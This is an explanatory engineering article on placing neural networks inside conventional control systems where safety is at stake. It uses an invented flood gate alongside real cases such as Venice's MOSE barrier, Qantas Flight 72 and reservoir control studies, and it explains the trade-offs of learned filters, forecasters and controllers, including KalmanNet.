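# Neural networks inside conventional control systems: forecasting, acting and verification where safety is at stake

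## Control loops that act on forecasts

A control system measures some part of the physical world and acts on it to keep it within wanted limits. A thermostat can wait until a room has cooled before it switches on the heating, but some hazards require action before they arrive. A storm surge barrier, a set of movable gates across an estuary or harbour mouth, can take hours to close, so it has to start closing before the high water arrives, which requires a forecast. Some barriers can close without human confirmation. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam closes automatically when the forecast water level is high enough, though a team stands by to intervene, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by its operator, Rijkswaterstaat.

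Engineers conventionally build such a system with control logic, which consists of handwritten rules that always give the same output for the same inputs and internal state. They can also replace one part of the system, usually the noise filter or the forecaster, with a neural network fitted to data. The network is then called the learned component, and the whole is called a hybrid system.

### An invented flood gate

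The example below illustrates the trade-offs with a fictional weather station that controls a gate to keep the sea out of a low-lying town. All the numbers are invented.

| Property of the invented station | Value |
|---|---|
| Measurements | wind, air pressure, water level |
| Forecast | peak water level over the next 6 hours, renewed every 10 minutes |
| Level at which flooding starts | 3.00 m |
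| Time the gate needs to close | 2 hours |
| Fastest rise of the water | 0.5 m per hour |
| Cost of one closure | 1 unit |
| Cost of one unprotected flood | 50 units |

The water can rise by as much as 1.0 m during the 2 hours the gate takes to close, so in the worst case a gate that starts closing at 2.00 m shuts just in time. Without a forecast, the station would have to close the gate at 2.00 m on every rising tide, although many of those tides would turn well short of 3.00 m. With a good forecast, the town can avoid those unnecessary closures.

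The drawback is that the control loop depends on the forecast. The station produces a forecast every 10 minutes, which is 144 a day or about 52,600 a year. A fault that spoils one forecast in 10,000 would affect about five a year, mostly in calm weather, when it does no harm.

### The loop in five steps

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes a loop of sensors, a controller and actuators (the valves, switches and motors that do the physical work), in which changes in the process produce new sensor signals. A system that acts on forecasts needs a few more steps between the sensors and the actuators. At the invented station, the cycle runs as follows.

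1. Measure: instruments record the wind, the air pressure and the water level.
2. Filter: waves slap against the gauge and gusts shake the wind meter, so the raw readings jump about. A filter estimates the underlying value. Averaging the last half hour would smooth out the waves, but with the water rising at 0.5 m an hour the average would lag 15 minutes behind, and so read about 0.13 m too low.
3. Forecast: a model turns the filtered readings into a predicted peak for the next 6 hours.
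4. Decide: a rule compares the predicted peak with a threshold and issues a command to close, wait or reopen.
5. Act: motors move the gate.

The gate's movement then changes what the station measures next. Mooyaart, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Storm surge barrier performance*, describe how the water inside a barrier rises and falls during a closure, partly because of waves that the closing sets off and partly because of leakage, river flow and wind. The full cycle, including the effect of the system's actions on its later measurements, is called the closed loop. It matters for testing because a forecaster can score well on years of records from an open gate and still do badly on the readings that follow the first closure it triggers.

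### Written rules and fitted weights

The gate's control logic might include the line "if the predicted peak is at or above the threshold and the gate is open, start closing." Anyone who can read the code can find that line, ask why it is there and check it against the specification. The "internal state" in the definition includes whether the gate is already moving, which can change the right response to the same reading.

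A neural network contains no such line. It consists of many small units in layers, and each unit does the same simple sum:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the unit's inputs, such as the last few hours of wind and water readings. The w's are weights, b is a constant, and f is a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the forecast. To set the weights, a training program feeds in the readings from a past storm, compares the network's output with the peak that followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this over many examples. The network's response to a north-westerly gale on a spring tide therefore comes from the weights, not from a rule someone wrote for that case.

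A simple forecasting network whose weights are fixed after training gives the same output for the same input, just as conventional control logic does. Unlike control logic, it provides no written reason for that output that an engineer could inspect.

Neural networks are attractive for flood defences partly because they are fast. A physical model of the sea calculates the water's motion step by step over a large area, and forecasters must run it many times to estimate how uncertain the result is. A trained network needs only a fixed number of multiplications. Engineers also hope for accuracy, especially where noise or physical behaviour is hard to express in a formula. Venice illustrates the difficulty. In Eos' *For Venice's Floodgates to Work, Better Forecasts Are Needed*, the storm-surge researcher Stefan Talke lists what a forecast there requires: good data on weather and sea, the tides,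 the circulation, temperature and salinity, and the shape of a shallow sea floor. Tides and dredging keep changing the floor of the lagoon. A network can in principle pick up regularities in the records that the equations leave out, but engineers have to measure whether a given network does so.

### Missed and needless closures

Two kinds of error at the gate are dangerous. In a missed closure, the gate stays open or closes too late when the water rises above 3.00 m. In a needless or prolonged closure, the gate closes when the water would have stayed below 3.00 m, or stays closed after the danger has passed.

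Venice flooded on 8 December 2020 while its MOSE barrier, 78 gates across the inlets of the lagoon, was open. The barrier was still in a test phase, and operators raised it only for forecast tides above 130 cm. According to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2020), forecasts in the days before had reached 120 cm, and the barrier needed 48 hours' notice. CNN reported a tide of 138 cm. ANSA's *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods* (2020) reported the next day that when the authorities realised the forecast was off, it was too late to raise the gates. Eos gives a peak of 144 cm and an underestimate of only about 5 cm. But a forecast of 139 cm would have passed the threshold for raising the gates, so the larger error implied by the other reports looks more likely.

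Needless closures get less press coverage than missed ones, but they cost money and, if repeated often enough, erode goodwill. In Venice, the port wants few closures because each one stops shipping, while the shopkeepers want none missed. Small revisions to a forecast can reverse the decision to close. In the Dutch port of Delfzijl, the water authority announced that it would shut the passages through the dyke at nine in the morning, then called off the closure because the expected level at noon was 2.85 m, below the 3.00 m standard (Noorderzijlvest, *announced closure of Delfzijl coupures will NOT go ahead*).

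When a forecast is imperfect, reducing false alarms generally increases misses, and vice versa. *Storm Surge Barrier Protection in an Era of Accelerating Sea-Level Rise* (2020) reports that barrier managers typically close even on a small chance that the water will pass the trigger level, accepting more closures in return for fewer surprise floods. Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier maintenance*, measured the same trade-off on sixteen years of Dutch forecasts, using a model that warns maintenance crews of high water but does not move any gate. False alarms made up 33.1% of its outcomes, and requiring a higher probability before a warning reduced them but increased misses. At the invented station, one unprotected flood costs as much as fifty closures, so its designers should accept many needless closures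 to avoid one miss.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) cites a checklist that safety analysts use to search software for hazards. It lists five ways a function can go wrong: it does not happen, it happens when not required, it happens early, it happens late, or it delivers a wrong value. All five apply to the gate. If the gate closes late, for example, it traps water that has already come in, which leaves less room for water arriving from inland.

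### Why "closed" is not always safe

A designer might therefore decide to close the gate whenever there is doubt. The equivalent rule works for many machines. A stopped factory press, for example, is in a safe state, meaning that it can stay that way without causing harm. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces a definition of safe failure from IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics. Under that definition, a failure is "safe" if it triggers the safety function spuriously and so puts the equipment into a safe state. A needless closure would then be a safe failure, provided that a closed gate is a safe state.

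Suppose the invented gate stands across the mouth of a river. The storm that raises the sea also brings rain, which swells the river. With the gate shut, river water collects behind it and can rise past 3.00 m on the landward side, flooding the town without any seawater coming in. This is a serious risk at real barriers. Mooyaart and colleagues ranked four combinations of storm and barrier condition that could lead to extreme water levels at Rotterdam. Failure to operate ranked first, and an extreme river discharge building up behind a successfully closed barrier ranked second. Structural collapse and insufficient height ranked lower.

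Long closures also cause slower damage. *Effects of Storm Surge Barrier Closures on Estuary Saltwater Intrusion and Stratification* modelled the Hudson and found that closures of three days or more, when river flow is low, push salt intrusion beyond recent historical extremes and threaten municipal water supplies.

So the open gate is unsafe in a surge and the closed gate is unsafe in a river flood, even if the computer has shut down correctly. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) follows the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in defining a safe state as a condition of the controlled object, here the gate and the water on both sides of it, rather than of the computer. If switching off does not promptly lead to a safe state, the system must be fail-operational, meaning that it can keep working at some reduced level after a fault, as *Formal Verification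 of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains for cars. The gate therefore needs a second means of control, such as a simple fallback controller, and enough time to switch to it. When the water is at 1.50 m and rising at its fastest, flooding is 3 hours away and closing the gate takes 2, which leaves 1 hour to notice the fault and switch controllers.

### How the parts fail

Control logic goes wrong when its designers did not foresee a case or coded it badly. *Out of control* (HSE, 2003), a booklet from the British safety regulator, collects accidents with control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that, of 34 incidents, 44% had an inadequate specification as their primary cause, the largest share, and 15% arose in design and implementation. About three-fifths of the failures were therefore in the system before it began to operate.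 The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, though the regulator still judged its lessons valid in the 2003 edition.

Even systems with careful owners have such faults. In *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) translated a barrier's control design, some 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a mathematical model. They found at least one case in which, after pumps malfunction, the logic can run more pumps than the electricity supply allows. They also mention an earlier comparison that found discrepancies between the decision software and its specification. These are edge cases, rare combinations of conditions that the rules cover badly. Because the rules are written down, an analyst could find the faults before a storm exposed them.

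A network has edge cases too, and it will also return a number for an input unlike anything in its training data. If the invented station's records contain no storm from the south-east, the network may wrongly predict a peak safely under 3.00 m when one comes. That forecast will have the same format as every correct one before it, and the rule downstream will keep the gate open, as it should for such a forecast, without any fault in the code. Physical models miss storms as well, as Venice shows, but their equations still apply, within the limits of their assumptions, to weather that nobody has recorded, while a network's weights have no such backing.

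Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learning components where safety depends on them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system will fail safely when conditions shift. They have much larger networks in mind than a flood gate would need, but their argument also applies to small networks, because testing one component does not show how the whole system will behave.

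### Three design questions

The designers of a hybrid system therefore have to decide where in the loop to put the network, because an error in the filter carries into every later step, while an error in the forecast passes through at least one written rule before the gate moves. They also have to decide which inputs the network handles and which go to a fixed rule. Before the gate operates without a person in charge, they have to decide what someone must show about the network, the logic around it and the closed loop that the two form with the water.

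## Where a neural network can sit in the loop

A neural network can take over almost any step between the instruments and the motors. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, distinguish three roles for a network: estimating a system's parameters from signals, modelling how the process responds, and computing the control actions. For the flood gate, it helps to divide these roles further into six layouts, because the damage a wrong output can do depends largely on what lies between that output and the motors.

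### Noise filter or virtual sensor

A network used as a noise filter takes the raw gauge readings and returns the current water level without the waves. KalmanNet, for example, builds a network into a classical filter. A virtual sensor uses the same arrangement to estimate something no instrument measures directly, such as the water level at a quay without a gauge.

Suppose the filter's output is 0.50 m too low while the water is rising at its fastest. A closure that should start at 2.00 m then starts at a true level of 2.50 m, one hour before flooding. The gate takes two hours to close, so the town can flood even if the forecaster and the rule both work as designed.

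Conventional logic can catch many such errors by comparing the filter's output with the raw readings. The water rises by at most 0.08 m between forecasts, so a larger upward jump in the filtered level points to a fault. The half-hour average lags by about 0.13 m at most on a rising tide, so a much larger gap between the average and the network's output also suggests a fault. This second check can catch an error that grows too slowly for the first to detect. Neither check helps if the gauge has failed, which takes a second gauge to detect. A virtual sensor has no raw reading to compare with. Engineers therefore have to verify the size and delay of the filter's errors in storms as well as in calm weather, and with instruments that have frozen or dropped out.

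### Forecaster feeding a fixed rule

Here the network produces the 6-hour forecast from the filtered readings, and the written rule acts on it. A forecast that is too low can lead to a missed closure, and one that is too high can lead to an unnecessary closure.

The rule can reject impossible forecasts. If the water is at 1.50 m and can rise at most 0.5 m per hour, the peak over the next 6 hours must lie between 1.50 m and 4.50 m. But that range includes forecasts that should close the gate and others that should leave it open, so a wrong forecast can easily pass the check. A backup rule based only on the measured level would have to act at 2.00 m, which is the policy the forecast was supposed to replace.

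Engineers need to verify how often the forecast is wrong by enough to change the decision. The average error over a year is a poor guide to this, since most forecasts are for calm weather.

### Process model inside model predictive control

A fixed rule responds to a forecast in one predetermined way. Model predictive control (MPC) compares several possible responses before choosing one:

1. Take the latest measurements as the starting point.
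2. Simulate what would follow from each of many candidate sequences of actions.
3. Discard the sequences that break a stated limit, and select the cheapest of the rest.
4. Carry out only the first action of that sequence, then measure again and repeat.

In practice, an optimiser searches mathematically, so it does not have to try every sequence. Suppose the water at the invented station is at 1.50 m, and the model predicts it will keep rising at 0.5 m per hour until well past 3.00 m. Four of the candidate sequences would compare as follows.

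| Candidate | Simulated result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start closing now | gate shut at 2.50 m | 1 |
| Wait 30 minutes, then close | gate shut at 2.75 m | 1 |
| Wait 90 minutes, then close | water passes 3.00 m before the gate is shut | 51 |
| Stay open | flood | 50 |

The first two options score the same, and the designers might break the tie in favour of waiting. The station would then do nothing for 10 minutes, measure the water and run the simulations again. If the rise had slowed by then, the station might not need to close at all.

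The network performs the simulation in step 2. It takes the current state and a candidate action and predicts the water levels that would follow. Its main advantage is speed, since the optimiser needs many simulations at every step. *Online Gate-Driven Flow Control in Resin Transfer Moulding Using a Neural-Network Surrogate* (2026) uses two networks for an industrial process in which resin flows into a mould. One predicts the pressures at the sensors and is used for inference, and the other predicts how much of the mould will stay dry and is used for control. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), a network replaces a simulator of water pipes, although a learned agent chooses the actions there. The network predicts the change in flow and chlorine over one time step and uses that prediction as input for the next, so an error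 in the first step can grow in later ones.

The search adds a risk. The optimiser selects the candidate with the best predicted result out of hundreds, and this may be the one the network has overestimated most. A limit such as "keep the water below 3.00 m" offers little protection, because the optimiser checks it against the same prediction. The next measurement can reveal the error, but once less than two hours remain before flooding, the gate cannot close in time. Verification has to cover the actions the optimiser might select, including those missing from the records because operators have never tried them.

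Even with a faster model, MPC can be impractical because of the monitoring it needs. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) studies the drainage system of a city in eastern China, where the pumps currently switch on and off at set water levels. The paper also simulates an MPC that feeds rainfall forecasts and the state of the whole sewer network into a physical model. It describes this MPC as impractical for real use because it relies on monitoring the full state of the network.

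### Bounded correction to a conventional controller

A conventional forecaster, such as a physical model of the sea, can also keep its place while a network adjusts its result. The network takes the readings and the conventional forecast and returns a correction in metres. A line of ordinary code then cuts the correction to a fixed range, here 0.30 m either way:

corrected forecast = conventional forecast + c, where −0.30 m ≤ c ≤ +0.30 m

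This limit holds whatever the network outputs. Suppose a corrupted reading leads to a correction of −40 m. The code limits it to −0.30 m, so a conventional forecast of 3.40 m becomes 3.10 m. If the threshold is the flood level, 3.00 m, the gate still closes.

The limit applies to the forecast, however, and a small change in the forecast can have a large effect on the town. With the same fault, a conventional forecast of 3.10 m becomes 2.80 m and the gate stays open. The network can reverse the decision whenever the conventional forecast is close enough to the threshold. Designers could lower the threshold to 2.70 m, so that no correction can cancel a closure that a conventional forecast of 3.00 m would have triggered. Or they could allow only upward corrections, which would rule out the same error but also stop the network from preventing needless closures. They also have to keep the correction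 out of the starting point for the next conventional forecast, or errors of 0.30 m could add up from cycle to cycle.

The limit reduces large corrections even when they are right. Suppose the conventional forecast is 2.50 m, the true peak will be 3.30 m, and the network outputs a correct +0.80 m. The code passes on only 0.30 m, so the corrected forecast is 2.80 m and the town floods. A good network would be most useful in storms that the conventional model gets badly wrong, but these are often the unusual storms on which designers have least reason to trust the network.

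Robotics researchers use the same layout. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) keeps a stabilising controller unchanged and adds a correction of limited size, although its main controller is learned. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) builds the limits into the design and lets the correction fade when performance is normal.

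A limit can also be too strict to be useful. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) calculated a limit for a robot arm by assuming that every worst case occurs at once. This allowed the network about 0.04 newton metres of turning force, while the disturbances it was meant to cancel reached the scale of newton metres. The certified system would in effect have run without the network. The study therefore multiplies the limit by an adjustable factor, which allows useful corrections but loosens the guarantee.

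For the gate, engineers would have to verify to the highest standard both the conventional forecaster and the code that limits the correction. They would also need to test the network on cases near the threshold, where a difference of 0.30 m is enough to change the decision.

### Compressed copy of a table or optimiser

A neural network can replace a control method that gives good answers but needs too much memory or time. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, relies on a very large table of advice, which researchers have compressed into small networks. Engineers can copy an optimiser in a similar way. They run it in advance on many simulated situations, record its commands, and train a network to return the same command for the same measurements. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) explains that solving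 the MPC problem in real time can be prohibitive on the small computers built into equipment. It adds that a network of fewer than 100 neurons is typically enough for an accurate copy when the system is simple and linear, with few variables.

A copy is easier to verify than most networks because engineers can compare it with the original. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes an approach in which engineers first design the MPC to tolerate a stated error in its commands, then build an approximation whose error stays within that amount. CERN engineers have verified selected properties of a network that copies the optimiser for a cooling tower. But even an accurate copy reproduces the original's mistakes, and a copying error can leave the gate open in a surge. Since the optimiser no longer runs during operation, only a separate check on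 the commands can catch such an error.

Koo, Moradvandi and colleagues (2025), in *Flood control of reservoir systems*, tried this layout on the Daecheong reservoir in South Korea, which supplies drinking water to about 2 million people. A once-in-200-years inflow would fill its flood storage in about six and a half hours, so the operators have little time to calculate. The study's reference controller is an MPC with a 6-hour horizon, which at each step first searches for the best balance between competing aims, such as a safe water level, a low peak outflow and few changes to the announced releases. Because of this search, each step took about 8.5 minutes on average.

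The researchers built two faster versions. In one, a neural network replaces the optimiser and returns the release schedule directly. In the other, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, not a neural network) sets only the balance between the aims, and a conventional linear optimiser still calculates the releases. Both versions take less than a second.

The data came from 28 floods recorded between 1997 and 2020, of which 22 went to training, 3 to validation and 3 to testing. By varying the starting level and adding errors to the inflow forecasts, the researchers turned the 3 test floods into 165 cases. They ran all of them in simulation, with these average results:

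| Controller | Peak outflow (m³/s) | Peak water level (m) | Total penalty | Schedule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference MPC | 4,137 | 78.27 | 935 | 49 |
| Network in place of the optimiser | 4,167 | 78.09 | 3,208 | 927 |
| Random forest tuning the optimiser | 4,650 | 79.61 | 2,668 | 24 |

The network matched the reference closely on peak outflow and water level, but it changed the release schedule almost 19 times as often. That matters because the operators share each schedule with other flood-control organisations. The tuned optimiser made few changes but let the water rise to within 0.4 m of the reservoir's 80.0 m flood level. In one of the three test floods, its peak outflow was 4,570 m³/s, against 1,899 m³/s for the reference. Three linear optimisers with a fixed balance between the aims each broke a constraint in one of the three floods.

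Koo and colleagues then started a simulation with the reservoir at 75.0 m, below the lowest level in the training data, 75.95 m. The network returned an outflow of −844 m³/s, which would mean water flowing back into the reservoir through the dam. The tuned optimiser kept to the required minimum outflow of 52 m³/s, though the water later peaked at 79.90 m.

The researchers suggest a rule that replaces any outflow below the minimum with the minimum. It would have caught this error, but not a release that is possible but wrong. They also argue that running the linear optimiser during operation can guarantee that the constraints hold even in unseen cases. That seems too strong, because their own fixed-balance optimisers broke some constraints. An optimiser can keep the outflow within its limits because it sets the outflow, but the water level also depends on the inflow.

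### The network as the controller

In the remaining layout, the network takes in measurements and its output moves the gate. No written rule checks a forecast, and no optimiser imposes limits. A wrong output can do anything the motors can do, such as leaving the gate open in a surge, holding it shut while the river rises behind it, or stopping it halfway. Only limits on the motors or a separate monitor can catch the error, and engineers have to verify the whole closed loop.

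Fenn and colleagues discuss the equivalent in aircraft, a single channel in which the learned component must meet every safety requirement of the function it performs. They think this could be acceptable where those requirements are minimal but is unlikely to be where they are moderate or higher. Researchers are nevertheless trying the layout in simulation. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, for instance, an agent built on a large language model controls a simulation of the Chinese drainage system, using rainfall records and measurements from 13 places in the sewers.

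*FIDLAR* (Shi, Yin et al., 2024) uses one neural network to schedule gates and pumps in South Florida and another to evaluate the schedules. The aim is to release enough water before a storm to make room in the rivers for the rain, but not so much that water runs short afterwards. Both networks take as input the past 72 hours of data and the expected rain and tide for the next 24 hours.

Historical schedules are poor training examples for this task because some of them led to floods. The researchers therefore trained the second network, the Flood Evaluator, first. It learned from the records to predict the water levels that follow from a given schedule. They then fixed its weights and connected it to the first network, the Flood Manager. For each schedule from the Manager, the Evaluator predicted the water levels, and the training program calculated a penalty:

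penalty = c₁ × (height above the flood level)² + c₂ × (depth below the minimum level)²

The program added this up over all locations and hours, with c₁ and c₂ setting the relative importance of floods and wasted water. It then traced the penalty back through the Evaluator to compute how to change the Manager's weights. A line of conventional logic keeps every gate opening and pump setting within a fixed range, which rules out impossible values like the negative outflow at Daecheong.

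The data were hourly records from 2010 to 2020, with the first 80% used for training and the rest for testing. The researchers set the flood level at 3.5 feet (1.07 m) and the minimum at 0 feet. The Evaluator's one-hour-ahead predictions were off by an average of 0.047 feet (1.4 cm) across the four locations, compared with 0.185 feet (5.6 cm) for HEC-RAS, a widely used physics-based model.

| Schedules on the test data | Hourly levels above the flood level | Hourly levels below the minimum |
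|---|---|---|
| Historical operation | 427 | 5,116 |
| Genetic algorithm with the Evaluator | 343 | 1,817 |
| Flood Manager with the Evaluator | 114 | 617 |

A genetic algorithm searches by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate schedules. The researchers estimated that theirs would need 30 hours for a task that the Manager completed in 4.9 seconds. The same algorithm ran out of time when combined with HEC-RAS.

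The gain in speed is convincing, but the reduction in flooding is less certain. The 427 flood readings in the first row come from the record, while the 114 in the last row are predictions by the Evaluator, the same network that guided the Manager's training. The Evaluator's accuracy was measured on schedules that operators had used. The Manager's schedules differ from those, and its training favours schedules for which the Evaluator predicts too little flooding. Running the finished schedules through a physical model would have been a more independent check. The method also assumes reliable forecasts of rain and tide for the next 24 hours, which is reasonable for the tide but much less so for heavy rain.

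Shi and colleagues report no trial on the actual gates and claim only that the method's speed makes real-time flood management a possibility. A later thesis, *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026), presents the same design and again compares it with other methods in experiments.

### The layouts by authority

The table below orders the layouts by the network's authority, meaning how much its output alone can change what the gate does. The order is approximate. For example, a virtual sensor that nothing can check belongs further down than an ordinary noise filter.

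| Layout, from least to most authority | What the network's output sets | What can catch an error | What engineers must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded correction | a shift of at most 0.30 m in the forecast | the code that cuts the correction, except near the threshold | the conventional forecaster, that code, and the network near the threshold |
| Noise filter or virtual sensor | the water level that all later steps use | comparison with raw readings or a second gauge | error and delay, including in storms and with faulty instruments |
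| Forecaster feeding a fixed rule | the number that the rule compares with the threshold | range checks, for impossible values only | how often errors change the decision in storms |
| Process model inside MPC | the predicted result of every candidate action | the next measurement, if enough time remains | accuracy for actions that the records do not contain |
| Compressed copy | the command, in imitation of a known original | a separate check on commands | the largest difference from the original, and the original itself |
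| Controller | the command | limits on the motors, or a separate monitor | the whole closed loop |

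## Neural networks as noise filters

Since the 1960s, engineers have usually filtered noisy measurements with the Kalman filter, which the Apollo programme used to estimate a spacecraft's position and velocity. KalmanNet and its successors, described below, keep most of the Kalman filter's structure but use a neural network for one calculation.

### The Kalman filter for one water level

A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a new reading and gives more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. It measures accuracy by variance, the average squared error. P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor. At the invented station, the filter would repeat four steps every 10 minutes:

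1. Predict: start from the last estimate and calculate where the water should be now. The simplest model assumes that the level has not changed. Because the water may have moved, the filter adds a fixed amount, Q, to the variance of the last estimate, which gives P.
2. Compare: subtract the predicted level from the gauge reading. The difference is called the innovation.
3. Correct: add a fraction K of the innovation to the prediction. K is called the gain.
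4. Update the variance: multiply P by (1 − K), because the estimate is now more accurate than the prediction was.

The third step in symbols is:

corrected level = predicted level + K × (reading − predicted level), where K = P/(P + R)

In an invented example, the filter predicts a water level of 0.92 m and the gauge reads 1.02 m. If the prediction's variance P is 0.04 m², the prediction is typically off by 0.2 m. If the gauge's variance R is 0.01 m², the gauge is typically off by 0.1 m. The gain is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, the corrected level is 1.00 m, and its variance falls to 0.008 m². In rough water, R might be 0.16 m², a typical error of 0.4 m. The gain would then be 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2 and the corrected level 0.94 m.

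A filter that tracks several quantities, such as the level and its rate of rise, follows the same steps but uses matrices instead of single numbers. No other filter has a smaller average squared error if the system is linear, Q and R are correct, and the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one reading to the next. Those conditions seldom hold at sea, where a storm changes both the waves and the way the level moves.

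### When a true reading looks like a fault

Gauges sometimes give meaningless readings, for example when debris hits them, so designers often add a rule that discards any reading too far from the prediction. A common limit is three standard deviations of the innovation, whose expected standard deviation is the square root of P + R.

Suppose the gauge's data link fails just after the correction to 1.00 m, and the water then rises at its fastest for two hours. Without readings, the filter keeps predicting 1.00 m. If the designers chose Q from calm weather, say 0.0027 m² per step, P grows from 0.008 to only 0.04 over the 12 steps. When the link returns, the gauge correctly reads 2.00 m, which is 1.0 m above the prediction. With R at 0.01, the expected spread is √0.05, or 0.22 m, so the reading is about 4.5 standard deviations away and the filter discards it. Ten minutes later the gauge reads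 2.08 m, and the filter discards that too. With these values, its estimate stays at 1.00 m for as long as the water keeps rising, although the water has already passed 2.00 m, the latest safe level to start closing.

With R at 0.16 and the same P, the reading would be only 2.2 standard deviations away, so the filter would keep it. But with a gain of 0.2, the estimate would rise only to 1.20 m.

### Qantas Flight 72

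One remedy is to limit how long a filter can discard readings, so that a real change eventually gets through. The limit can create a new edge case, as it did on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 that pitched nose down while cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth on 7 October 2008. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, attributes the accident to a faulty sensor unit combined with a flaw in the conventional software that filtered its readings.

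The aircraft had three units that measured the angle at which the wings met the air. When all three agreed, the flight computers used the average of the first two. When the first or second differed significantly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with single spikes, but not with several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

On that flight the second and third units worked normally throughout, but the first began sending false values, probably because its processor attached one measurement's label to another's value. It marked the false angles as valid. About two minutes later, spikes 1.2 seconds apart got past the filter and the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than 2 seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

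The manufacturer had reviewed, simulated and tested the system during its development in 1991 and 1992 without finding the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate low enough to satisfy the certification rules for an effect of that severity. Ordinary operation was therefore very unlikely to reveal the flaw before it hurt someone.

A fixed filter can thus fail on an edge case even after careful review. The aircraft's filter accepted false readings and the gate's filter in the example above rejected true ones, although both ran as written. Airbus could correct the rule responsible, but engineers who found a similar fault in a neural network would have to retrain it, then check that it still handled the cases it had handled well before.

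### Delay and over-smoothing

Even when a filter accepts every reading, it can respond too slowly. Suppose the gain stays fixed and the filter still predicts no change between readings. While the water rises steadily, the estimate settles at a constant distance below the true level:

lag = rise between readings × (1 − K)/K

A low gain increases this lag but removes more noise. The share of the sensor noise that remains in the estimate is √(K/(2 − K)). For the invented station, with the water rising at 0.5 m per hour, the trade-off looks like this:

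| Gain | Sensor noise left | Lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | 0.02 m | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.33 m | 40 minutes |

The smoother estimate lags behind the rising water, so relying on it can let the town flood, even though it looks better on a chart. If a backup rule closes the gate when the estimated level reaches 2.00 m, a gain of 0.2 delays the command by 40 minutes, until the true level is 2.33 m.

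Over-smoothing also flattens short peaks. With a gain of 0.2, a surge that adds 0.50 m in an hour and drains away in the next appears in the filtered record as about 0.30 m, 20 minutes late. A true peak of 3.10 m could therefore enter the records as 2.90 m, below the flood level. If engineers train a forecaster on those records, it will learn to predict peaks that are too low.

A forecaster can learn to compensate for a constant delay, but the delay varies in any filter whose gain changes with the weather. A filter that also estimates the rate of rise can remove the steady lag. But when the tide turns, its estimate keeps rising for a while at the old rate and overshoots, which can cause a needless closure.

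### KalmanNet and the learned gain

Ideally the gain would be low in choppy water and high at the start of a surge, but engineers rarely know the noise covariances Q and R well enough to calculate it. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) keeps the formulas for predicting and correcting and uses a neural network only to compute the gain.

The network is recurrent, meaning it carries memory from one reading to the next. The memory is necessary because the right gain depends on the size of recent errors. The inputs are differences, such as the change since the last reading, the innovation and the size of the last correction. Taking differences removes most of the predictable movement and leaves mainly noise.

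Training the network requires records of both the noisy readings and the true values. A flood authority could collect these by installing a more accurate second gauge for a trial period. Training reduces the squared error of the corrected estimate, so nobody has to work out the correct gain in advance.

In a linear simulation, KalmanNet matched the accuracy of a conventional filter that had the right model and noise levels. It also did so on sequences ten times as long as those used in training, while a recurrent network without the filter's structure failed completely. When the model was slightly wrong, KalmanNet was more accurate than the conventional filter. One simulation of a chaotic system rotated the observations by 1 degree, a change that the filters' models did not include. At the lowest noise level, KalmanNet's squared error was about one thirty-fifth that of the extended Kalman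 filter, a version for nonlinear systems.

The KalmanNet paper's only test on real recordings used a Segway robot whose position had to be estimated from noisy speed readings. Errors in speed add up, so the estimated position drifts. KalmanNet had about half the squared error of the conventional filter, which followed the drift. However, the test used a single sequence of 277 readings, and the training data came from the same drive.

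### Restoring the error estimate

KalmanNet returns a gain but no variance. The 3-standard-deviation rule therefore can't be applied, because there is no expected spread to compare the innovation with. The forecaster also gets no measure of how uncertain its starting level is.

The gain alone does not determine the error variance. A gain of 0.8 fits P = 0.04 and R = 0.01 as well as P = 4 and R = 1, but the typical prediction error is 0.2 m in the first case and 2 m in the second. In *Bayesian KalmanNet*, Dahan, Revach and colleagues (2023) found that engineers could extract the variance from existing learned filters only in some settings, and only with extra knowledge of the system.

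Dahan and colleagues' method, published in a journal in 2025, runs several randomly varied copies of the network on the same reading. It takes the average of the copies' estimates as the level and their spread as the error estimate. Estimates of 1.95, 2.00 and 2.05 m indicate a small error, while 1.60, 2.00 and 2.40 m indicate a large one. Dahan and colleagues report that these error estimates were reliable in synthetic and navigation tests. But copies trained on the same records can also agree on the same wrong level when a storm is unlike any in those records.

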